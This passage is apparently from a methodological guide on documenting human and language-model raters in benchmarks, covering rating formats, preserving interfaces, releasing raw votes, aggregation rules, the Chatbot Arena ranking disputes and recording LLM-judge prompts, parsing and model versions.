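It is unclear which format is more reliable. Otani and colleagues say that comparing images is usually easier for raters and gives more consistent answers, but Wiles and colleagues found that raters agreed less when comparing images side by side than when using the word-by-word and question formats. Otani and colleagues still chose a rating scale, since an image can win a comparison just because the other one is poor, and the result means little once the competing model is out of date.

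Side-by-side formats also need a rule for ties. *TIT-Score* (2025), a benchmark of images generated from long prompts, let raters answer "left", "right" or "tie". It also recorded a tie when every member of an expert panel gave a different verdict. Users of the final labels can't tell whether a tie means the images seemed equally good or the experts disagreed completely. A separate code for "no majority" would fix this.

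### Smaller details and how to record them

The order of items can change votes. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence in three crowdsourced datasets that a rater's answer depends partly on the previous item. A poor item can push the next score up or down. Shuffling the items separately for each rater keeps this effect from favouring one system, but some of it remains in each vote, and it can be measured only if the makers save each rater's order.

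Another team can repeat a check for raters who prefer the left or right side only if the vote file records which output was on the left. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) randomised the sides for each case, tested each rater for such a preference, and excluded every judgment from those who had one.

Image size can reveal which model made an image or make it look sharper. Otani and colleagues found that one paper displayed every image at 256 by 256 pixels while others mixed resolutions, and that papers often left out such details. *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026) padded every generated screen design with white to the same proportions so that raters could not guess its source. Chiang and colleagues set all audio clips to the same volume and asked listeners to wear headphones, and *Evaluating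 Long-form Text-to-Speech* discarded ratings from listeners without them.

Some text-to-image papers show raters a real photograph next to the generated image, which gives them a standard to judge against. The order in which raters see the reference and the model's output matters too. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, raters first edit the scoring criteria with only a reference answer on screen. They see the model's answer after the criteria are locked, so they can't adjust the criteria to suit it.

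None of these experiments varied time limits or default values, but both are worth recording because they could plausibly affect ratings. A time limit may lead raters to rely on quick impressions. If a slider starts at 3 and raters can submit without moving it, some of the 3s will come from people who skipped the question.

| Detail | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scale and labels | The text for every point, including points with no label; the direction and step size |
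| Layout | Outputs and questions per screen; every system that raters saw in the same session |
| Order | The shuffling rule, plus the position and side for each vote |
| Images and video | Displayed size, padding, zoom and playback controls, and permitted devices |
| Sound | Volume adjustment, replays, and whether and how the makers checked for headphones |
| Reference answer | Whether raters saw one, how the screen described it, and when it appeared |
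| Ties and skips | The options and their wording, and how each one counts in the final label |
| Time | Limits per item and per session, and the actual time for each vote |
| Defaults and corrections | Preselected answers, required fields, and whether raters could go back |

Software can record much of the rating process automatically. The application behind *CLR-voyance* stores each submission with the rater, the case, the type of task, the number of interactions, the time and whether it is a draft. For the rest, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) suggest in *Preregistering NLP research* writing down in advance what raters will see and how much freedom they will have over when and how quickly they work.

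Pilots often lead to changes in the interface, which should also be recorded. *STRIDE* (2026), a benchmark of how well generated movement paths match a text description, tested a draft interface on 12 people. The raters struggled to choose numerical ranges for things like walking speed, so the team added pictures to most of the options. As with the guidelines, each vote then needs the interface's version number.

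### A repeat that needed the authors' help

Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, show how hard it can be to get an old interface running. They repeated a 2022 study by Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich, who had built a program that finds phrases a machine translation has omitted or added without support. In that study, two linguists each checked about 700 highlighted phrases, decided whether each was badly translated, and picked a reason from a list.

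Vamvas and Sennrich documented their work better than most. They published the data, the code and the raters' judgments, and their two-page guidelines included six worked examples. They also published their adapted version of Doccano, a free labeling program, but Doccano later changed and the adaptation stopped working with it. When Plátek and colleagues went back to the old version, they found that some of the other software it relied on was no longer available, and that newer versions of that software didn't work.

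The team finally asked the authors, who had kept the whole interface as a Docker image. A Docker image packages a program with the other software it needs, so that it runs on another computer without further installation. The team could then show its raters the same interface.

They also found an error in the script that calculated the results. When a sentence had several highlighted phrases, the script kept only the last judgment and overwrote the others. Correcting this restored 54 judgments in the original data and 56 in the new data, under 4% of the total. To stay comparable with the published figures, the team used the original script for its main comparison:

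| Share of highlighted phrases that raters confirmed | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that were real additions | 2.3% | 1.95% | 16.4 |
| Additions with any translation error | 7.4% | 6.77% | 8.9 |
| Omissions that were real omissions | 36.3% | 14.23% | 87.1 |
| Omissions with any translation error | 39.4% | 22.09% | 56.1 |

CV* measures, in percent, how much repeated scores differ, and lower is better. For two scores, it is almost exactly the gap between them divided by their average. Plátek and colleagues print 19.56 and 15.34 in the last two rows, but these are the standard deviations before dividing by the average. The correct values, given here, show a much worse match.

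The results for additions therefore matched the original closely, but those for omissions did not. The program still did better on omissions than on additions, as in the original study, but the gap shrank from 34.0 percentage points to 12.3. The reasons raters chose matched least well. The original raters marked 107 phrases as bad translations that left out only trivial or obvious information, and the new raters marked seven.

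The interface was identical, so it can't explain these gaps, but the raters differed. The original study took place in Zurich, while the new raters came from two German universities, and one of these raters studied public health rather than language technology.

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *HumEval'23 Reproduction Report for Paper 0040*, repeated the same study separately. They also failed to get Doccano running, so they used a Google spreadsheet with two drop-down menus. They had to convert the data to a spreadsheet and back, which the instructions did not cover. They couldn't find how the original authors had calculated their percentages, so they compared counts instead.

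Calculated from those counts with the corrected script, the share of supposed omissions that raters judged badly translated was 40% in the original study, 35% with the spreadsheet and 23% with the original interface. The spreadsheet team came closer, perhaps because both of its raters were translation students and practiced on a sample first. Each study had two raters, so a different pair could easily have reversed the order. Still, using the same interface is clearly not enough to get the same votes.

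### Four ways to preserve an interface

Plátek and colleagues recommend distributing the interface as a container. A container is the most complete record, but it isn't always worth the effort. The times below are rough estimates and assume the interface already works.

| Format | Time for the makers | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Under an hour | Build something similar, guessing at whatever the makers left out |
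| Screenshots | About an hour | Copy the wording, scale and layout, but not the shuffling, timing or checks on answers |
| Source code | A few hours to tidy and explain | Read exactly how the program behaves, and run it while the software it depends on is still available |
| Container | A few hours, or a day or two for a team new to containers | Run the same interface, and check details that nobody thought to describe |

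Every benchmark with human votes should include screenshots of the rating interface, which are useful and take little effort to provide. *TTSDS2* (2025), a speech benchmark, includes one for each of its three listening tests, which use different scales. If the screen changes during the task, more than one screenshot is needed. *CLR-voyance* shows the screen both before and after the model's answer appears.

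Source code is necessary when the interface's behaviour matters, as with random order, synchronised video or time limits. A container is most useful for software that the dataset's makers wrote or adapted, because nobody else maintains it. Before releasing a container, they should remove the raters' accounts and votes. In the translation study, for instance, each rater signed in to a project labelled with their name.

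Dataset makers who collect votes on a commercial platform can't share the platform itself, but they can publish the task page and its settings. Otani and colleagues released their Mechanical Turk task this way. *STRIDE* keeps its questionnaire online, where anyone can try it with a made-up rater code. The site will work only as long as someone maintains it, so a saved copy should go with the dataset.

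Whatever format the makers choose, someone outside the team should try to start the interface using only the published files, on a computer that has never run it. Plátek and colleagues concluded that it is almost impossible to publish a fully reproducible study without trying to reproduce it from start to finish. Vamvas and Sennrich had published more than most teams do, but a year later two groups of specialists could not start their interface.

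## Releasing the raw votes

Another team can use the guidelines and the interface to ask new raters the same questions. To check the makers' conclusions from the original answers, the team needs the raw votes and the code that turned them into reference labels.

### The vote table

The simplest format is a table with one row per vote. The offensive-comments benchmark from the guidelines example works well here, because its makers reworded clause 3 and then collected new votes on item 212, the comment about the landlord. Four of the rows for that item might look like this:

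| Item | Rater | Vote | Date | Seconds | Guidelines | Interface | Place in session | Left out of the final label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | r07 | Offensive | 4 March | 11 | 1.0 | A | 31 | Yes: replaced by votes under version 1.1 |
| 212 | r11 | Not offensive | 4 March | 16 | 1.0 | A | 8 | Yes: replaced by votes under version 1.1 |
| 212 | r19 | Offensive | 5 March | 2 | 1.0 | A | 55 | Yes: failed 4 of 6 check questions |
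| 212 | r42 | Not offensive | 10 March | 14 | 1.1 | A | 17 | No |

The guideline and interface codes refer to saved copies of the guidelines and interface that the makers release with the table. If raters compare two outputs side by side, the table also needs a column for which output was on the left.

The rater code and the date matter most when the same person judges an item twice. *Consistency is Key* reviewed 56 papers that measured how much raters agreed with themselves, and 15 of those papers did not give enough information to work out the time between the two votes. Two of the papers tested different intervals, and both found that raters became less consistent as the interval grew.

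The table should keep rejected votes and record why each was rejected. Leaving them out sometimes makes little difference. Peterson and colleagues had 2,571 people label 200 CIFAR-10 images each and removed 14 who failed the attention checks. The published total of 511,400 votes covers only the other 2,557 people, so it leaves out 2,800 votes, about 0.5% of those collected. ChaosNLI removed 14.1% of its raters through practice and monitoring, so a reader has more reason to ask whether the cut-off affected the labels.

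Existing datasets show that this format is practical. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, distributes a copy of Peterson's data that lists each rater's code, label and reaction time for every test image.

The filtering and aggregation code should run on the full vote table and produce the published labels, because a written description easily misses a step. For example, *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) describes a public file of 1,799,991 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public choose between answers from two unnamed AI models. The official ranking notebook first drops some of the votes on the 0.1% most repeated prompts, which leaves 1,670,250. Someone who ranked the models from the file alone would use about 130,000 votes that the official ranking leaves out. Arena has not published the rule it used to pair models when these votes were collected, so outsiders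 can't recreate that step.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose three raters check ten outputs from each of two systems and flag any with an error. All three raters flag the same four outputs from System X, and nobody flags the other six. For System Y, one rater flags eight outputs, two raters flag another, and nobody flags the last.

| Aggregation rule | System X | System Y | Fewer errors |
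|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least two raters flagged the output | 4 of 10 = 40% | 1 of 10 = 10% | Y |
| Any rater flagged the output | 4 of 10 = 40% | 9 of 10 = 90% | X |
| Share of all votes that are flags | 12 of 30 = 40% | 10 of 30 = 33% | Y, narrowly |

System X scores 40% under every rule because its raters never disagree. System Y's score depends almost entirely on how the dataset's makers treat eight cases that only one rater flagged. If the errors are hard to spot, the other two raters probably missed them and the "any rater" rule is better, but the majority rule is better if some raters flag anything unusual.

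If a benchmark released only majority labels, it would show a clear win for Y, and readers couldn't discover that another reasonable rule reverses the result. Releasing the number of flags per output would let readers compute all three rows, but they still couldn't tell who flagged an output that received only one flag.

The rater codes might show that rater C cast all eight lone flags, while A and B flagged the ninth output. Without C, System Y has an error rate of 10% and beats System X under every rule. C may be careless or may be the only one reading closely, and C's answers to the check questions would help to tell which. If the eight flags came from all three raters in roughly equal numbers, subtle errors would be a more likely explanation.

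Real datasets have the same problem. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, which left no majority, so a tie-breaking rule decided about half of the expert labels.

Jha tried several rules for resolving split votes. When a split counted as a tie, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% of the items. When a split went to answer A if either rater had chosen it, and otherwise to B, they did so on 29.8%. Neither rule changed the order of the six models, but under another rule, which gave priority to A, then a tie, then B, four of the six ranked differently with the experts than with the crowd. Jha attributes that result to raters choosing B far more often than A, which a reader would need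 the raw votes to discover.

### What researchers have done with released votes

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of release, from the final label alone to the votes with information about each rater:

| What the makers release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final labels | Score a system under the makers' rule |
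| The share of votes for each answer | Try some other rules, and find the contested items |
| Each rater's votes, under a code | Remove or reweight raters, and see whose views the majority leaves out |
| The same, plus raters' backgrounds | Compare groups of raters |

Each label's share of the votes is already useful. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image classifier on vote shares and, for comparison, on the usual single labels for the same images. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images chosen to be unlike them, such as zebras for the "horse" class. Cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, improved much more, falling by 29% and 38% respectively. Vote shares evidently contain information that a single label discards, such as that 30 people called a picture a cat and 20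 called it a dog.

Vote shares can also correct a benchmark's labels. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of a set of contested items, which changed the majority label on 31.8% of those from MNLI and 25% of those from SNLI. In a third dataset, where each original label came from one person and the items were not chosen for being contested, the new votes changed the label on 10.6%. The votes are also useful for testing newer models than the ones Nie and colleagues tested. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses them to measure how closely such models' probabilities match the spread of human answers.

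Users need rater codes to find out whose judgments the majority label represents. In three datasets with individual votes, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each rater's answers with the majority label on the items that rater had judged. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. For whether a text was positive or negative, about a third of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because each rater's own vote counted toward the majority.

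Some of those people may have been careless. But the sentiment dataset also recorded raters' backgrounds, and the average kappa was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The team recommends that dataset makers release individual votes, preferably without names, and include raters' background information when they can do it responsibly.

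Jha used rater-level votes to test whether it matters if raters are experts or crowdworkers. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, so no tie-breaking was needed, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order.

That agreement partly reflects luck and the small number of models. Resampling the items changed at least one model's position in 28% of trials. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, changing the raters would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's position, and with twenty models it would be almost certain to. The estimate assumes that the raters affect each model independently, and six models are too few to check that properly.

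Jha planned to use four datasets but could use only two. In one of the others, no two raters judged the same item, and the other had only combined scores, without rater codes.

### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, makers can collect many votes on a few items or a few votes on many. Earlier raw votes are the best guide, because they show how much scores differ between items and how much raters differ on the same item. If every vote comes from a different person, the uncertainty in a system's average score follows from a standard formula:

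variance of the average = (variance between items + variance between raters ÷ votes per item) ÷ number of items

Suppose both variances are 1 on a five-point scale, and the makers can afford 1,000 votes. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, would be:

| Design | Standard error of the system's average | Standard error of one item's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 vote each | 0.045 | 1.00 |
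| 200 items, 5 votes each | 0.077 | 0.45 |
| 100 items, 10 votes each | 0.105 | 0.32 |

For an average score, more items are better than more votes per item. But with one vote per item, the makers can't measure agreement, and the score of any single item is close to useless. A benchmark that needs a dependable reference label for each item needs several votes per item, and one that measures the spread of opinion needs many more. If people are evenly split on an item, the share of votes for one answer has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. Collecting more votes per item also makes more sense when items are expensive to write.

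In practice, each rater judges many items, so one harsh rater can lower many scores, and the formula will be too optimistic. Makers can check this by resampling the real votes. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, propose drawing three raters at random for each item, calculating alpha, and repeating this 100 times. They then do the same with four raters, five, and so on. There are enough raters once the standard deviation of the 100 alphas is no more than about 0.01. This shows when agreement has become stable, not whether it is high.

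### Comparing two groups of raters

Raw votes from two collections also let researchers check whether raters in one agree with raters in the other. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo released four million judgments of facial expressions in videos with *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021). Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos on the same platform with the same form.

Their measure, cross-kappa, works like the other chance-corrected scores, but every pair of votes contains one from each city:

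cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the cities ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Cross-kappa is low when raters within each city hardly agree, even if the two cities respond the same way overall. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the square root of the product of the two cities' own agreement scores. The result is close to 1 when the second collection matches the first as well as the raters' own consistency allows.

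| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For awe, the adjustment gives 0.082 ÷ √(0.121 × 0.117) = 0.69. Individual raters hardly agreed about awe in either city, but the two cities' average judgments were fairly similar. Dividing by such small numbers makes the result unstable, though, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

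Contentment is the more worrying case. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed among themselves more than raters in Mexico City or Budapest did, but showed no agreement with raters in either city. Mexico City and Budapest matched each other reasonably well, with an adjusted score of 0.85. The Kuala Lumpur raters were evidently applying the label consistently, but to different faces. If the makers had collected votes only there, they would have reported a respectable score of 0.64 and had no reason to doubt the labels.

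### A leaderboard that outsiders could partly test

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known case in which outsiders have used released votes to test a public ranking. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one of them or for a tie. Arena then gives each model a score with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches:

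probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Before Arena rescales the scores for display, equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two matches with the same result. It has also suggested dropping ties.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched the released votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a file of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing them moved that version from second place to first.

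| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions, expert raters) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is a worst-case test because the search looks for the most damaging votes, and losing votes at random would do much less damage. The basketball result also shows that a lead can be fragile even with good data if two competitors are nearly equal. Still, a reader who knows that two votes separated first place from second would not choose between those models by rank.

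In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) made a broader criticism, reporting that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to visitors, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Some of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

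The study covered about two million votes, most of them from Arena's public files. Those files did not include the 27 private versions, which the team found by collecting 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. The team could not see the private versions' final scores, so it could not measure directly how much anyone had gained by choosing the best version.

Instead, the team ran simulations and an experiment. It submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that is allowed to keep the higher score gains from the noise. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models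 would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes came in.

The two sides' estimates of the gain were further apart. In one place, Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for ten versions, and in another, about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the site. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as people kept voting. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company.

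Arena and its critics also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, but their figures are compatible. Arena said the critics put the share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share for fully open-source models only. Models with downloadable weights but less open terms account for another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena has since changed several of its practices:

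| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released more than 2,000 votes involving Llama 4, after Meta had entered a version customised to please voters, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025) |
| June 2025 | Began a public list of retired models, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* |
| July 2025 | Released 140,000 recent conversations, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* |
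| September 2025 | Began marking scores as "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive (LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*) |

Arena has also published its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, though the history contains scores but no votes. It has not adopted the critics' main recommendation, which was to publish every score, and companies can still test several private versions of a model and withdraw them.

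Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, promises that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", but it also says that Arena releases only a fraction of the data. Outsiders can therefore run the code and test how stable a ranking is on the released votes, as Huang and colleagues did, but they can't recompute today's scores or check what happened to the private versions. Fuller release is possible. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site, run by the French government, that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and publishes its data continuously under an open licence.

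### Reasons to withhold votes

**Identifying raters.** Raters can be identified even after their names are removed. If the makers release the platform's worker codes, anyone who has hired the same person there can link the two sets of answers. Exact timestamps reveal a rater's working hours, and a rare combination of age, nationality and language can point to one person. Being identified is dangerous for anyone who does the work in secret.

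Makers can give each rater a new random code for each dataset and destroy the key when they no longer need it. They can replace clock times with the day of the project and the number of seconds spent, which still lets others study speed and consistency. Age ranges are safer than exact ages. Raters' backgrounds can go in a separate file that researchers get only after signing an agreement not to identify anyone. A person needs to read free-text comments before release.

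**Consent.** Raters who agreed to do a paid task have not necessarily agreed to have their individual answers published. The dataset's makers should ask before the work starts, because they may not be able to reach the raters afterwards. One sentence like this is usually enough: "We will publish your answers under a random code, without your name or account details." If an older collection lacks this consent, the makers can ask their ethics board whether they may release each item's vote shares instead, which would still let others try most aggregation rules.

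Releasing data is harder for sites where volunteers write the items, since people type personal details into chatbots. Arena cites privacy as one reason for withholding its full conversation logs. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena runs tools such as Google's Sensitive Data Protection service to remove personal information before it shares anything. Automatic tools will miss some of it, so it is safer to release the votes without the text when the text isn't needed. Huang and colleagues needed only a table of model names and votes to find the two decisive votes, though they needed the text to see why those votes were unusual.

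Evaluators may withhold raw votes for commercial reasons. Companies may not want competitors to see how an unreleased model performed, and a firm that sells evaluations may regard its votes as its main asset. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses "private" for any evaluator that hides part of its process, including public leaderboards such as Arena.

Withholding votes from the public can also favour some of the companies that the benchmark ranks, because those companies may still have access to the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data through their own models. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to that model, while one that relies on another firm's servers could request only 20% of the data involving its models.

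The usual compromise is gated access, in which researchers apply and sign an agreement. Arena has a similar programme, which offers up to $50,000 per project and may give selected researchers access to data. The drawback is that the operator chooses who checks its work, though an independent archive could decide instead. Delayed release is better when information needs to stay secret only briefly, as with an unreleased model. The dataset's makers can set a date in advance and publish all the votes on that date, including those for model versions that were never released.

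**Leakage into training.** Votes on a benchmark's items reveal its answers, and detailed scoring rules reveal what raters reward. Developers may train on them once they are online, deliberately or by accident. To test how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it beat Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. It won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of the training data came from Arena. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly adapted to this kind of test. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

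Keeping part of the test private is the best protection. The makers of a 1,000-item benchmark could choose 200 items at random and release everything about them, including the rejected votes. For the other 800, they would keep the answers and votes private and publish only totals, such as the agreement score and the number of exclusions. Because the choice is random, outsiders can use the public items to estimate how often a different rule for combining votes would change a label in the private part.

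Outsiders still have to trust the makers about the 800 private items. The makers can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When they retire the items and release the votes, anyone can confirm that the file is the original. The makers should also keep examples from the private items out of the published rater guidelines.

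## Documenting a language model used as a rater

Many benchmark makers now use a language model in place of some or all of their human raters. The model, which researchers call a judge, receives a prompt containing the item and returns a label or score. Some makers run a judge once, to produce reference labels. Others run it every time someone tests a new system, because the answers are free text that a simple program can't mark.

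Half of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used a model judge, and a fifth of those used it for qualities that no person rated. The sample includes only papers with human raters, so these figures leave out studies that rely on models alone.

Some researchers collect human votes to check the judge. At EMNLP, the share of papers in which people and a model judge rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. The 2023 and 2025 figures come from a language model's reading of the papers, because the human readers covered neither conference. Among the papers that people read, Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when human votes were used to check a judge. Unless a paper explains who voted and what instructions they were given, readers can't tell how much the judge's agreement with those votes means.

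### The four records in another form

| Record for human raters | Equivalent for a model judge |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | The exact prompt, including any general instructions sent before the item, and every earlier version |
| Training material | Examples in the prompt, the items used to choose between prompts, and the prompts that the makers rejected |
| Interface | The text or images the model received for each item, their order, any shortening, and the required answer format |
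| Raw votes | Every complete output, including failed ones, next to the verdict taken from it |
| Who the raters were | Model name and dated version, date of use, sampling settings, reasoning setting and number of runs |

Dataset makers who already have guidelines for human annotators can start from those, but will probably have to add to them. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that people learn from feedback during training, while a model needs the same knowledge in writing.

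*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* tests a way to revise the written guidelines that a language model follows when it labels text. The model uses the human annotators' guidelines to mark terms such as diseases in ten medical abstracts that experts have already labeled. A program compares the two sets of labels and finds the most common kind of error. The model then explains the error, drafts a rule with an exception, and adds it to the guidelines. The cycle repeats until the labels stop improving. In one case, the model had skipped conditions that appeared in a list of a patient's features, and the new rule required it to mark each one.

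The researchers tested the method on 100 other abstracts. They conclude that it can improve the guidelines, though they see substantial room for improvement. Dataset makers who use a similar method should publish the original guidelines, the revised ones and the ten documents, so that nobody later tests the judge on the documents used to revise its guidelines.

The text that a model receives can matter as much as the prompt. *Who Annotates in NLP?* gave three proprietary models the full text of each paper. It gave three models with downloadable weights only the passages that a program picked out as likely to describe rating work, or the start of the paper if the program found none. The proprietary models matched the agreed human answers 72% to 80% of the time, and the others 63% to 67%. The missing text may explain some of that gap, but readers can suspect this only because the paper describes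 what each model received.

### Keeping the output next to the verdict

A judge returns text, and a program called a parser turns it into a verdict. Parsing errors can look like real results. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge marked 200 answers from a small model, and the totals were 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers knew this was wrong because they had read some of the incorrect answers themselves. Their parser had searched for "CORRECT" first, found it inside every "INCORRECT", and counted those answers as correct.

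The same bug could easily affect the offensive-comments benchmark from earlier sections, because "not offensive" contains "offensive". A table of judge outputs for item 212 would reveal it:

| Item | Prompt version | Run | Full output | Parsed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 1.1 | 1 | "Not offensive. The writer is repeating the landlord's insult." | Offensive |
| 212 | 1.1 | 2 | "Verdict: not offensive" | Offensive |
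| 212 | 1.1 | 3 | "The comment describes a dispute about heating." | Unreadable |

Anyone with this table can correct the first two verdicts without running the model again. A reader with only the last column would take the item for a clear case of offensive language.

Makers also need a rule for unreadable outputs, such as the third one. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers from one system and the parser finds 600 correct, 300 incorrect and 100 unreadable:

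| Rule for unreadable outputs | System's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 600 of 900 = 66.7% |
| Count them as incorrect | 600 of 1,000 = 60% |
| Count them as correct | 700 of 1,000 = 70% |
| Assign a verdict at random | About 65% |

The difference can be much larger. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) reports both scores for one of the models it tested, 4.64 when unreadable outputs counted as zero and 27.38 when they were left out. The scores differ this much because only 17% of the outputs were readable.

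A hidden rule for scoring unreadable outputs is worse than a harsh one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process for improving a judge's prompt that accidentally deleted the scoring guide. The judge's outputs became unreadable, and the parser silently replaced each score with a 3. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The process therefore selected the broken prompt, and a person caught the mistake.

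A few sentences are enough to report well how a rater's outputs were parsed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) lists its parsing steps, gives the rule for unreadable outputs, and states that none of its 72,620 outputs needed the rule. When many outputs are unreadable, dataset makers can publish a range instead of a single score, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does for one judge.

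A readable score can be either the number the judge prints or the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, it will usually print 4, but the weighted average is 4.4. *JudgeMoE* (2026) therefore asks makers to report the score range, the rule for extracting the score, and whether they used the printed score or the probabilities.

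### Versions, settings and retired models

A provider can suddenly replace a model used as a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect of such a change by scoring the same machine learning research proposals with old and new versions of three open models, using the same prompt.

| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in which proposals made the top 30% |
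|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of these changes would happen anyway, since running the same version twice also changes the list. For Mistral, the update added only 14 percentage points to the change seen between runs of the same version. More seriously, the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, so someone who read a few outputs might not have noticed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores.

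Hosted models show similar shifts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five version changes moved the average score by 19 to 133 points. The largest shift was a 133-point drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that made this switch between two years would see its students' scores fall sharply even if their writing had not changed.

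During the study, the provider also cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli had already collected its scores for the Portuguese essays but could not collect any for the English ones.

A larger or newer judge isn't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and found a robust gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Successive releases of MiniMax, another company's model, brought no robust gain. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) warns that a prompt tested on one version of a model may not work as well on the next.

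The record needs the model's exact version and the dates it was used. A name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough, and even a more specific name may be an alias that the provider can point to a new version. For a model with downloadable weights, the dataset's makers can give the code that identifies the exact files.

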